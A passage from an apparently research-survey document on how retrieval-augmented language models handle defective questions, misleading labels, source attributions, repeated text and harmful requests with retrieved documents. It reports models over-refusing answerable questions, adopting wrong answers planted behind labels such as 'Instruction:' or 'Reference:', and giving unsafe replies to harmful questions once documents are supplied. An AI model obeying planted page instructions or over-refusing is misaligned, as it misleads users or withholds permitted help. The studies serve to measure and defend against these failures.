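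Each defect comes in three strengths. At the lowest, a competent reader should answer despite the defect. At the two higher strengths, it should decline and pick the right reason from a list of codes. Refusal accuracy is the share of cases at those two strengths in which it does both. The best single-passage score was 73.0%, by Claude 4 Sonnet. With several documents, Claude fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%.

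Readers fail a defective question if they answer it or if they decline for the wrong reason, so a score below 50% does not mean that they answered more than half of these questions. The next table shows the two errors separately, averaged over the models.

| Defect | Example | Answered anyway, one passage | Right reason, one passage | Answered anyway, several documents | Right reason, several documents |
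|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could be an animal or sports equipment | 50% | 31% | 32% | 38% |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million | 12% | 83% | 44% | 42% |
| Missing information | The chief executive's name is absent | 12% | 88% | 57% | 29% |
| False premise | The question assumes a "Mars division" that does not exist | 4% | 53% | 12% | 53% |
| Wrong level of detail | A city's average income, from two people's salaries | 6% | 8% | 53% | 3% |
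| Opinion sought from facts | Which painting is more beautiful, from their dimensions | 10% | 50% | 33% | 26% |

When a single passage had the wrong level of detail, readers almost never chose the refusal code for that problem, but they answered only 6% of the questions. In 82% of cases they declined with the code "missing information", which is a fair description when the passage has two salaries and the answer requires a city's average. A user would be no worse off with that code. The results with several documents are more worrying because readers answered more than half the questions whose documents lacked a necessary fact. Muhamed and colleagues found that unrelated documents sometimes obscured the relevant one. In one case, a passage about a "charging foul" in sport led a model to misread a question about credit charges.

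Detecting a defect and classifying it are separate skills, and a model can score well on detection by refusing too often. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the single-passage cases that called for a refusal, but it declined more than 60% of the cases it should have answered. When it declined, it gave the right reason only 54.1% of the time. On average, models wrongly declined about a third of the answerable cases with one passage and nearly half of those with several documents.

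Larger models refused more accurately in two of the three model families, although the paper's abstract states that neither larger models nor longer reasoning improved performance. Refusal accuracy roughly tripled between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and rose from 5.1% to 19.3% between the smallest and largest OLMo 2 models. In the Qwen 1.5 family, it stayed below 17% at every size up to 72 billion parameters. The result on reasoning comes from Claude 4 Sonnet alone, which gained less than one percentage point when it could use up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning. Newer models may make better use of longer reasoning.

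Muhamed and colleagues conclude that training can improve refusals, but the evidence is still thin. OLMo 2 models trained on both good examples and pairs of better and worse responses scored on average only 2.8 points higher than versions trained on good examples alone. RefusalBench also does not test the case that readers failed in GRAB-RAG, a single passage that is clear, consistent and false.

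### Pages that name only the category

A page can be true and relevant without giving the answer. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studies pages that name the broader category the answer belongs to. If the question is which disease lovastatin treats and the expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, a page that says "hyperlipidemia" rules out most diseases but does not specify which form.

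One experiment used 856 multiple-choice questions about drugs, each with five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell". Where possible, the wrong diseases were closely related to the right one. Some pages named the exact disease, some named only its category, and others mentioned neither. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 83.8% of questions when the page mentioned neither, but on only 55.3% when the page named only the category.

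Those two figures come from different questions, however, and Qwen already abstained less often on the second group in the closed-book setting.

| Type of page | Abstained with no page | Abstained with the page | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 59.4% | 83.8% | +24.4 points |
| Category only | 32.1% | 55.3% | +23.2 points |

Category-only pages and silent pages made Qwen more cautious by almost the same amount. With silent pages as the baseline, the effect of the category name shrinks from 28.5 points to about one, which is well within chance. Against the same baseline, category-only pages lowered abstention by 22.1 points in OLMo 2 and 18.2 in Granite 3.1, the other two readers of similar size. Across all three readers, abstention fell by an average of 13.8 points, while wrong answers rose by 7.7 points and right answers by 6.1.

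A second experiment gives better evidence because it keeps the question fixed. Rayeed and colleagues took 130 pages that named the exact disease and made two versions of each. One replaced the disease's name with its category, and the other deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease.

| Reader | Abstained, sentences deleted | Abstained, category named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.0% | 43.8% |
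| Granite 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 40.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 18.5% | 7.7% |

Here all three readers, including Qwen, abstained less when the category was on the page. Abstentions fell by an average of 17.4 points, but wrong answers rose by only 5.1, so right answers must have risen by the other 12.3. Some readers may have known the disease and needed only a hint to commit to it. Others may have worked by elimination. The typical disease category in the study has just three members, so some of the wrong options probably came from outside the named category, and a reader could rule them out. The category name clearly makes readers more willing to answer, and some of that added willingness is justified.

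Readers can be very confident in the errors that remain. Given a page that described moxifloxacin only as a treatment for pneumonia, all five models in the study picked a particular bacterial pneumonia, with probabilities as high as 1.00. Telling the readers to abstain when a page named only a broad category raised abstention by 15.2 points on those pages, but also by 14.0 points on silent pages and 9.1 points on pages that gave the exact answer. The instruction seems to have made the readers more reluctant to answer in general without teaching them to recognise a category. When Qwen2.5 14B answered from a category-only page, it was no more accurate than the 7B version (58.4% compared with 59.4%).

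The effect also appeared outside medicine. On 900 questions about which species eat, infest or pollinate which others, pages that named only the genus or family lowered abstention by 14.3 points compared with silent pages, and most of the extra answers were wrong.

The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem, because it offers no way to answer "hyperlipidemia". When Rayeed and colleagues asked 120 questions without options, no model gave the exact disease from a category-only page, but between 17.5% and 45.0% of answers gave the category. Such an answer is less specific than the user wanted, but the page supports it. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that a system could look the category up in a medical ontology, a structured list of diseases and their subtypes. With the right category, that list contained the exact answer 98.5% of the time. Finding the right category was much harder,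 because a drug's page usually mentions several. Lists built by matching names on the page contained the answer for only 19.8% of facts.

### Scoring partial answers

Most of these experiments score each question as a whole, although a real question often has several parts and the passages may cover only some of them. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, scored each part separately in a pilot with 30 cases. In one case, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough. The reference material might cover only the first two parts.

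When the prompt supplied this material without saying how to use it, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B made them about 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material, and to say when it did not cover a part, cut these rates to 0% and 6%. This agrees with the GRAB-RAG result for missing evidence and extends it to a newer model.

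Most of the remaining errors were overstatements. For example, where the material said that most programmes require a score of 6.5, an answer gave 6.5 as the score needed. A judge giving a single verdict would probably mark such an answer correct, and even a judge looking for the error can miss it. Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge, found an unsupported addition in 2% of the answers Haiku gave to covered parts under the added instruction, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one in 17% of the same answers. Without the added instruction, Haiku handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than Llama according to the Haiku judge, but the Sonnet judge found no clear difference between the two readers.

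### When the label is wrong

A more basic problem is knowing which contexts lack the answer. Checking every context by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers often rely on the dataset's lists of relevant documents. If the retriever returns none of the listed documents, they label the context insufficient and count any answer as a failure.

Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, found that this shortcut is often wrong. In one conversation, a user asked why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. The retriever returned a document that answered the question by explaining that the meters use an enzyme specific to glucose. The dataset listed that document as irrelevant, even though another document, listed as relevant, contained the same passage word for word. Under the shortcut, a reader would lose a point for answering correctly and gain one for abstaining.

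One experiment tested four search methods on 858 questions from conversations. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, judged whether each set of five documents supported the reference answer.

| Search method, from weakest to strongest | Contexts with no listed document | Share of those that contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search on the latest question | 72% | 28% |
| Keyword search with the conversation history | 35% | 45% |
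| Several keyword searches with rewritten questions | 23% | 68% |
| The same, plus a vector search | 18% | 72% |

The label gets worse as the retriever improves. A strong retriever usually finds a listed document, and when it doesn't, it tends to find something nearly as good, such as a copy of the listed page or a neighbouring section. With the third method, the answer in 41% of the mislabelled contexts came from a document that the dataset's creators had collected as a distractor for the same question.

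A lenient judge could produce the same pattern by crediting any document on the right topic, so Kochergin and Konovalov checked the labels. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 250 contexts without seeing the search method or the original label. Excluding contexts with a partial answer, it confirmed the "insufficient" label for 70% of contexts from the weakest search but only 21% from the strongest. The researchers also tested whether a reader could use the supposedly insufficient documents. Qwen3 4B answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly when phi-4 had found the answer in the context and 23% to 30% when it had not. Without documents, it answered about 1% of the first group correctly, so the documents must have supplied most of that group's correct answers.

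Replacing the shortcut with labels based on content changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of 258 comparisons between readers or search methods. The shortcut also made the retriever's score look like the best detector of insufficient context, although that score does not involve reading the documents for an answer. The problem was smaller in MTRAG, a benchmark whose human annotators chose the relevant passages while holding the conversations, but 23% to 40% of the contexts without a listed passage still contained the answer.

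Older abstention results may contain a related error. Park and Lee labelled a question unanswerable if the exact wording of the answer did not appear in the documents, so a document that gave the answer in other words would have counted as lacking it. GRAB-RAG chose its distractors with a similar text search, but its readers almost never answered from distractors when told to abstain, so probably few of the distractors contained a reworded answer.

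Kochergin and Konovalov recommend judging each retrieved context by its content, using judges from more than one model family. They also advise first testing every judge on documents from an unrelated conversation, where it should find no answer. Qwen3 14B made no errors on this test, but SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, wrongly marked 31% of the unrelated contexts as containing the answer.

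## Experiments that change only how a passage is presented

A reader's answer can change even when every fact in a passage stays the same. To measure this, researchers hold the content fixed and vary only the label in front of it, the source it is attributed to, its position or the number of times it appears. Any change in the answer then comes from the presentation. Some changes are reasonable, so researchers need a standard for judging the results.

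| What varies | Tarnwick example | How much it should matter |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Reference:" or "Example:" before the sentence that gives 1921 | Not at all as evidence, though it may show what the user wants |
| Named source | The town archive or an anonymous account gives 1921 | As far as one source is more reliable and the attribution is genuine |
| Order | The page giving 1921 comes before or after a page giving 1908 | Not at all |
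| Repetition | The page giving 1921 appears twice | Not at all, because copies are not independent sources |

### Labels in front of a wrong answer

Zhu and colleagues used 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with ten options each. For each question, they picked one wrong option at random and placed a sentence before the question, such as "The answer is (B)" followed by the option's text. They varied only the label on that sentence. The adoption rate is how often the reader chose that wrong option.

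| Reader | Correct with no assertion | Adopted, no label | Adopted, "Instruction:" | Adopted, "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

With no label on the passage, GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer on 72.4% of questions. The rate was 80.2% under "Reference:" and 71.6% under "Evidence:", so "Reference:" raised it by about 8 percentage points and "Evidence:" did not raise it. Most of the 84-point gap between "Instruction:" and "Example:" comes from "Example:" lowering adoption below the unlabeled rate.

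Even "Example:" did not fully stop GPT-5.5 from choosing the planted answer. With no assertion, it got 14.6% of the questions wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over nine wrong options, it would have chosen the planted one on fewer than 2% of questions. The same estimate for Qwen is about 6%, close to its rate of 7.8% under "Example:".

The label mattered more when GPT-5.5 had to reply with a short phrase and the options had no letters. Adoption was 15.2% with no label, 76.0% under "Reference:", 52.6% under "Instruction:" and 5.2% under "Example:". Adding "Reference:" raised adoption by 61 points, though the word provides no evidence. Scoring short phrases takes some judgment, but a manual check of 200 replies changed no rate by more than 0.6 points.

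For Qwen, Zhu and colleagues also measured the log-probability of each option just before the model answered, and subtracted the correct option's value from the planted one's. The average difference was 9.20 under "Instruction:", 9.15 under "Reference:" and −5.70 under "Example:". If these are natural logarithms, the odds were nearly 10,000 to 1 for the wrong option under the first two labels and about 300 to 1 against it under "Example:". The label therefore changed which answer the model favoured before it generated any text.

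The effect depends heavily on the task. On grade-school arithmetic problems, GPT-5.5 never adopted the answer from a misleading earlier solution, probably because it could work out the right one itself. The wording of the assertion also matters. The effect shrank when the assertion looked more like a passage ("A background passage states that the answer is (A)"), with GPT-5.5 adopting the wrong answer on 39.4% of questions under "Reference:", 39.2% under "Instruction:", 29.8% with no label and 23.2% under "Example:". A real web page would resemble the test even less, because it would state a fact about the world rather than name an option's letter. Across six versions of the assertion, Qwen's adoption rate was 23.5% under the strongest label and 10.2% under "Example:", a far smaller gap than in the main test.

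### Obedience or misreading

A reader that outputs B after "Instruction: The answer is (B)" may simply be following the instruction. The sentence is in the same prompt as the question, nothing shows that it came from a retrieved page, and a user who typed it might well want B. The low rates under "Example:" can be defended in a similar way. Prompts often include worked examples with answers to other questions, so there is good reason not to apply an answer with that label to the question at hand. The 84-point gap therefore partly measures how well GPT-5.5 follows the usual meanings of labels.

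This objection is much weaker for "Reference:", which is not a command. When GPT-5.5 gave short answers, it adopted the wrong answer more often under "Reference:" than under "Instruction:", which obedience cannot explain. A reader could still treat a reference line as an answer key that the user trusts, so some of the 76% may not be misreading.

Two further tests help separate the effect of a label's meaning from that of its form. Llama 3 adopted the wrong answer on 73.4% of questions with no label and on 88.4% under the nonsense label "Zorple:", slightly more than under "Instruction:". A label therefore doesn't need any authority to raise Llama 3's rate. GPT-5.5 appears to be more sensitive to meaning. In one run it adopted the wrong answer on 82.6% of questions under "Reference:" alone, but on 28.2% when the whole reference was inside an "Example:".

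Developers comparing two readers, or two versions of a system, have to use the same labels in both, because a change of label could look like a change in the reader. This practical lesson is narrower than the headline figures suggest. But obeying an "Instruction:" line that comes from inside a retrieved page is a fault, because the page's author has no authority over the reader.

### Named sources

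In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested labels that identify who made a statement, which "Reference:" does not. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, events and other entities, so no model could know the answers from training. The two tables in a pair disagreed about one fact, such as a date of birth, and 13 open-weight models had to choose between the two values.

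The experimenters then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user. Their score for a source preference is

SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

where A is the value in one of the tables. They ran every pair in both orders, so a model that always chose the first table would show no preference.

All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Government agencies ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, with individuals and social media users at the bottom. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

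A civil registry is probably a better source for a birth date than an account called @GrantedMortal7505, which makes much of this ranking defensible. However, a claim falsely credited to a registry would get the same benefit.

The models responded less sensibly when no sources were given and nothing in the prompt could settle the conflict. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, and only the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave it more than 50%.

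Real source names also affect models. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' preferences varied more among news outlets than among publication venues or shopping sites. Such preferences can help if they favor reliable sources. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), ordinary retrieval-augmented readers treated documents from reliable and unreliable outlets as equally valid, and giving them information about the outlets' credibility improved their verdicts. Stripping source names from passages removes a possible means of deception, but also some real evidence.

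### Human and machine authorship

Labeling a document as written by a person or a machine mostly changes which document a model cites. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, gave three older models ten retrieved documents per question, only one of which contained the answer, and asked for an answer with citations. The prompt labeled each document as written by a person or by a language model.

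The cleanest comparison uses the same human-written documents and swaps only the labels. In the table, "human" means that the document with the answer was labeled human and the other nine were labeled machine, and "machine" means the reverse. Citation precision is the share of a reader's citations that point to the document with the answer.

| Reader | Citation precision, "human" | Citation precision, "machine" | Correct answers, "human" | Correct answers, "machine" |
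|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% | 44.8% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4% | 45.7% | 80.8% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 65.8% | 78.4% | 79.4% |

Across the main tests, which used two question sets, the human label improved the precision or recall of citations by 3 to 18 percentage points but barely changed the answers. The effect is therefore weak by the definition of suggestibility used for answers, though a wrong citation still misleads a user who tries to check the answer. The prompt explicitly mentioned authorship, which may have made the labels more influential than a byline on an ordinary page.

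When passages aren't labeled by author, readers can instead favor the one written by a language model. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) paired a passage retrieved from Wikipedia with one that a language model had written for the question, where only one of the two led to the right answer. On cases from Natural Questions, GPT-4 answered 91.3% correctly when the generated passage was the right one, but only 17.7% when the retrieved passage was. It had answered all of the questions in the second group correctly when given only the retrieved passage.

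To control for generated passages that matched what the readers had already memorized, the researchers selected questions on which the closed-book answer differed from the answers in both passages. GPT-3.5 still gave the generated passage's answer 67.8% of the time and the retrieved passage's answer 12.9% of the time.

The researchers found two likelier causes. Generated passages resembled the questions more closely, and they were complete, whereas the retrieval system had cut Wikipedia articles into chunks of about a hundred words. To test completeness, the researchers had models write longer passages, cut them to the same length as the retrieved ones, and chose cases where both passages resembled the question to a similar degree. On Natural Questions, this reduced GPT-3.5's preference for generated text from about 7:1 to about 3:1.

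The two passages differ in content, so this comparison does not test presentation alone. But it fits with another of Abolghasemi's results, from a study where the machine-written documents were close paraphrases of retrieved ones. Without labels, all three readers cited slightly more precisely when the document with the answer was the human original and the rest were paraphrases. Machine authorship alone gave a document no advantage there, so the advantage in the earlier study probably came from passages written to fit the question.

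### What makes a passage convincing

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, had already found that how well a paragraph fits the question strongly affects which answer the reader gives. They collected real web paragraphs on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. In each trial, they gave a reader one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and told it to use only those texts. They tested each pair in both orders and paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its trials in which the reader gave the answer that paragraph supported.

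Wan and colleagues found that paragraphs closer to the question won more often in every model they tested except GPT-4, four of the five. This correlation might exist because closer paragraphs also had better arguments, so they edited the paragraphs and measured how the win rates changed. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end.

Adding a first line that repeated the question and said the text was about it raised win rates substantially. Adding keywords or a single sentence that made the paragraph's position obvious also helped. Adding scientific references or more information, or rewriting the text in a more objective or technical style, had little effect or lowered the win rate.

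Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and neglect features that people use to judge credibility. The first claim is well supported, since a line repeating the question adds no evidence and any website owner could insert one. The second is less clear. A language model added the references while editing a finished paragraph, so they gave the paragraph's claim no real support. A reader that ignored them may have been right to do so, even if they would have impressed a human.

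Later work suggests that tone does matter for some judgments. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, wrote several headlines for each of 60 events and had four Chinese models rate them on five-point scales. Compared with a neutral headline, an emotional one raised the event's severity rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and a positive one lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52. The emotional headlines had this effect even though the models also rated them as more misleading.

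Supplying the article's text with the headline reduced the shift in severity ratings by 54% to 80%. This is encouraging for systems that retrieve whole passages, but the task was rating, not answering factual questions. The emotional headlines also replaced exact numbers with approximate ones, so part of the shift may reflect a change in content.

### One claim, repeated

Schuster and colleagues tested whether readers tend to follow a majority because they count sources or because they respond to the amount of text supporting an answer. They first set a government agency's table against one from a social media user, then strengthened the social media side in three ways. The results table shows how far each addition moved the 13 models on average.

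| Support for the social media answer | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

When a single table carried the names of two social media users, the models' preferences hardly changed and they still favoured the government's answer, even though a second user who agrees is at least some new evidence. An extra copy of one user's table, which adds no evidence, made all 13 models favour the social media answer. The models were evidently responding to repeated text and largely ignoring the number of sources. This is a clear case of suggestibility, and duplicated pages are common on the web.

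*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) studies paraphrased repetition. Its dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions with about nine web documents each. Naphade recorded a model's closed-book answer, then added opposing documents, up to ten, until the answer changed. The added documents were distinct in one condition and paraphrases of a single document, written by a language model, in the other.

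| Reader | Changed its answer, distinct documents | Changed its answer, paraphrases | Average documents needed, distinct | Average documents needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The last two columns count only cases in which the answer changed. When Llama had one or two documents, distinct documents changed its answer more often than paraphrases did. As the number of documents grew, paraphrases began to change its answer more often, and at the largest number they changed more answers in every model.

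The result may overstate the power of paraphrase. GroupQA averages fewer than five documents on each side of a question, whereas a language model can produce as many paraphrases as the experimenter wants. If the distinct documents ran out first, the paraphrases had more chances to change the answer. The dataset also labels three-quarters of the web documents as weak, and a paraphrase may be clearer than the text it replaces. Finally, as *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) notes, GroupQA's controversial claims have no ground truth, so a changed answer is not necessarily a worse one.

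Repetition also had somewhat less effect when the reader started with one document on each side. Models then needed more evidence to change their answers, and distinct documents influenced Llama more than paraphrases did. Paraphrases still sometimes had more influence on the smaller models.

Repetition does not always make a claim seem truer. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) had models rate posts in a simulated social network. Repetition raised Gemma 3 4B's truth ratings more than its other ratings. It raised all of Qwen2.5 7B's ratings by about the same amount, and another model became slightly more sceptical of repeated posts. Yet Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B were both among the 13 models that favoured the repeated table in Schuster and colleagues' test. Repetition may influence a model more when it chooses between two conflicting passages, which is closer to what a retrieval-augmented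 reader does, than when it rates one statement at a time.

### Order, model size and stated reasons

Naphade also gave models one document supporting their closed-book answer and one opposing it, then swapped the order. All the models kept their answer more often when the supporting document came first, though for Llama the difference was only 3.5%. Other experiments have found the opposite. In the health study by Amirshahi and colleagues, for example, GPT-4.1 did better when the helpful document came second. Position can matter, but neither position is consistently stronger across readers and prompts. Wan and colleagues and Schuster and colleagues ran both orders, which keeps the effect of position from distorting other comparisons.

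Larger models seem to move less in response to evidence. Naphade defines a model's plasticity as the average size of the change in its probability of "yes" when it receives the documents D for a question q:

PL = average of | P(yes | q, D) − P(yes | q) |

He reports 0.0074 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1 8B, a tenfold difference. These values look too small for the definition. They nearly equal the change in each model's average probability (0.007 and 0.078), in which movements towards "yes" and "no" cancel out. Llama also changed its answer on 12.1% of all questions when it received the full set of documents, which is hard to reconcile with an average movement of less than one percentage point.

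A separate analysis of ten Llama and Qwen models gives more plausible results. The fitted curve is PL = 0.180 · x^(−0.097), where x is the number of parameters in billions. On this curve, PL is about 0.12 at 70 billion parameters, sixteen times the figure reported for Llama, and falls by only a third between 1 and 70 billion. However, model families differed widely, and the analysis used only 100 questions. A lower PL also does not necessarily mean that a model judges passages better.

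Asking a model which passage influenced it does not reliably detect any of these effects. For 200 questions, Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document's removal would change its decision most, then removed each document in turn and measured the change. Llama named the right document on 26% of the questions. With about nine documents per question, a random choice would be right roughly 11% of the time, so the model's reports contained some information but were usually wrong. Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing a single paragraph was from 1 to 5, and the ratings had little relation to how often the paragraph won.

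Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning changed the average probability of "yes" by only about half a percentage point, and concluded that the reasoning mainly justified answers the model had already reached. The prompt made that outcome more likely, because it asked for reasoning only after the model had given its first answer. A test in which the model reasons before answering would show whether it can discount repeated or mislabelled text.

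## Experiments with harmful requests and retrieved documents

A reader that refuses a harmful request without retrieved documents should also refuse it when given ordinary documents. Researchers test this by asking the same harmful questions with and without documents from untampered collections.

### Five Wikipedia paragraphs

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions from nine existing datasets. The questions covered 16 kinds of risk, from malware to unlicensed legal advice. A keyword search of English Wikipedia supplied five paragraphs for each question. The experiment compared two nearly identical prompts, one telling the model to use only its own knowledge and the other telling it to use only the retrieved paragraphs. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, classified each reply as safe or unsafe.

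Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe replies markedly more often when given documents. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and these replies spread from seven of the 16 risk categories to all of them. A third prompt, which let models use both the documents and their own knowledge, produced nearly the same rates as the documents-only prompt.

One possible explanation is that the paragraphs themselves contained harmful answers. To check this, An and colleagues had two models screen them, then reviewed by hand those that both flagged. They counted a set of five paragraphs as unsafe if even one contained a harmful answer. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe replies for eight of the models.

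| Reader | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe documents were much more likely than safe ones to lead to unsafe replies, but they were so rare that 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe replies came after safe documents. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe replies tripled with safe documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate hardly changed, so safe documents do not make every model less safe.

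The first two columns cover slightly different questions, because the second leaves out questions that retrieved an unsafe set of documents. This makes little difference, because even if all of GPT-4o's unsafe closed-book replies were to questions with safe documents, its closed-book rate of unsafe replies on those questions would be only 3.8%.

### How a harmless page could weaken a refusal

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe replies that followed safe documents and found two patterns. In some, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it turned passages about climate change denial and how to counter it into material for a misleading speech. In others, the model added harmful details from its parametric knowledge, despite a prompt instruction to use only the documents.

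They suspect that both patterns have the same cause. Safety training mostly uses requests without documents, whereas a retrieval prompt asks the model to combine information from sources, so the model may treat a harmful request as an ordinary summarising job. Once it has started to answer, it uses whatever it knows in order to be helpful. They did not test this explanation directly, but they did find that one document was enough to change some models' behaviour and that adding more tended to raise the rate of unsafe replies.

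The second pattern is surprising in Llama 3 8B, because the model relied closely on its documents when the questions were harmless. Given five random paragraphs, it answered only 0.3% of a sample from Natural Questions correctly, so it rarely answered from memory.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, found that models also refused less often when they ran as agents that could search Wikipedia. On 200 unsafe prompts, the refusal rate fell from 98% to 86% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 96% to 85% for GPT-4o-mini. Refusal rates also fell in larger models, but by less. On a set of 250 harmful tasks, the rate fell from 82% to 24% for a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 91% to 70% for a 27-billion-parameter one.

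For Llama, retrieving a single document caused most of the loss, and a more accurate search did not prevent it. Yu and colleagues conclude that the loss is largely independent of what the agent retrieves, but they did not run the test this conclusion needs, which is to supply documents on an unrelated subject. Their agents also had instructions to search and answer, which the plain models did not. Yu and colleagues suggest that such instructions may compete with safety training, so the documents may not cause the whole effect.

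*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that retrieve records of their past tasks. Records of harmless tasks sometimes turned a safe response into an unsafe one, which the paper attributes to the records' focus on carrying out actions.

### Gemma's apparent safety

Gemma 7B seems to be an exception in the table, since its rate of unsafe replies fell when it received safe documents. To test whether it was reading them properly, An and colleagues gave all eleven models 445 harmless questions with documents containing the answers. Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often because it misclassified the documents as irrelevant. The other models answered 64% to 78% correctly and refused less than 5%.

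A model that cannot find a harmless answer in a document will often fail to find a harmful one too. Poor reading is only part of the explanation, because Gemma also had working safeguards. It gave unsafe replies to just 3.4% of the harmful questions when it had no documents to read.

### Four conditions in RAG-Safety-Bench

In An and colleagues' experiment, the search determined what each reader saw. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, chose the documents themselves so that they could vary one thing at a time. They had a language model write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could help answer, and used 346 of them in the main test. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters received each question in four conditions:

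- No documents.
- One article that contained the answer. A check by another model found that 58% of these articles answered the question fully and the rest answered it in part.
- Two or three articles on the same topic that did not contain the answer.
- Up to three random articles on harmless subjects.

Accuracy in the table is the share of each model's replies that conveyed the specific harmful information in a reference answer, so higher accuracy is worse.

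| Reader | No documents | Article with the answer | On-topic articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |

All five models read well enough to use the articles. On a separate set of harmless questions, they answered 82% to 92% correctly when given a document containing the answer. The better readers tended to give fewer of the harmful answers (the correlation across the five models was −0.70), which is the opposite of what Indira Saravanan and Fraser had expected. This could mean that the more capable models also have better safeguards, but five models are too few to establish a pattern.

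The researchers measured harm separately from accuracy by running three safety classifiers on every reply and counting it as harmful if at least two flagged it. Accuracy was generally higher than judged harm. Some of the accurate replies not judged harmful described historical events, while others explained a harmful technique in detail but added that the information was for educational purposes. A reply can also be harmful but inaccurate, for instance if it describes a different dangerous method from the one in the reference answer.

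By this second measure, all five models were most harmful with the article containing the answer and least harmful with random articles. With on-topic articles, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful as with no documents, or less so, and Phi was slightly more harmful. Qwen was clearly more harmful than with no documents, though much less so than with the article containing the answer. Its accuracy rose by less than two percentage points, so accuracy alone would not have shown most of this change.

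One of Qwen's replies closely matches An and colleagues' second pattern. Without documents, the model refused to answer a question about a weapon. Given on-topic articles, it noted that they lacked the information and then listed steps from memory. Given random articles, it noted only that the information was missing.

### Unwilling or unable

The low rates with random articles are weak evidence that readers would refuse harmful requests on safety grounds. The prompt instructed readers to use only the documents, so a reader given three articles about birds should abstain on nearly any other subject, harmful or not.

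Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore sorted refusals into those where the model was unwilling to help and those where it was unable to find the answer. The second kind generally became more common with on-topic articles, and more common still with random ones. In one case, Phi refused a question as harmful when it had no documents. When the same question came with articles about gardening, it replied that they did not cover the subject and gave no warning about the request.

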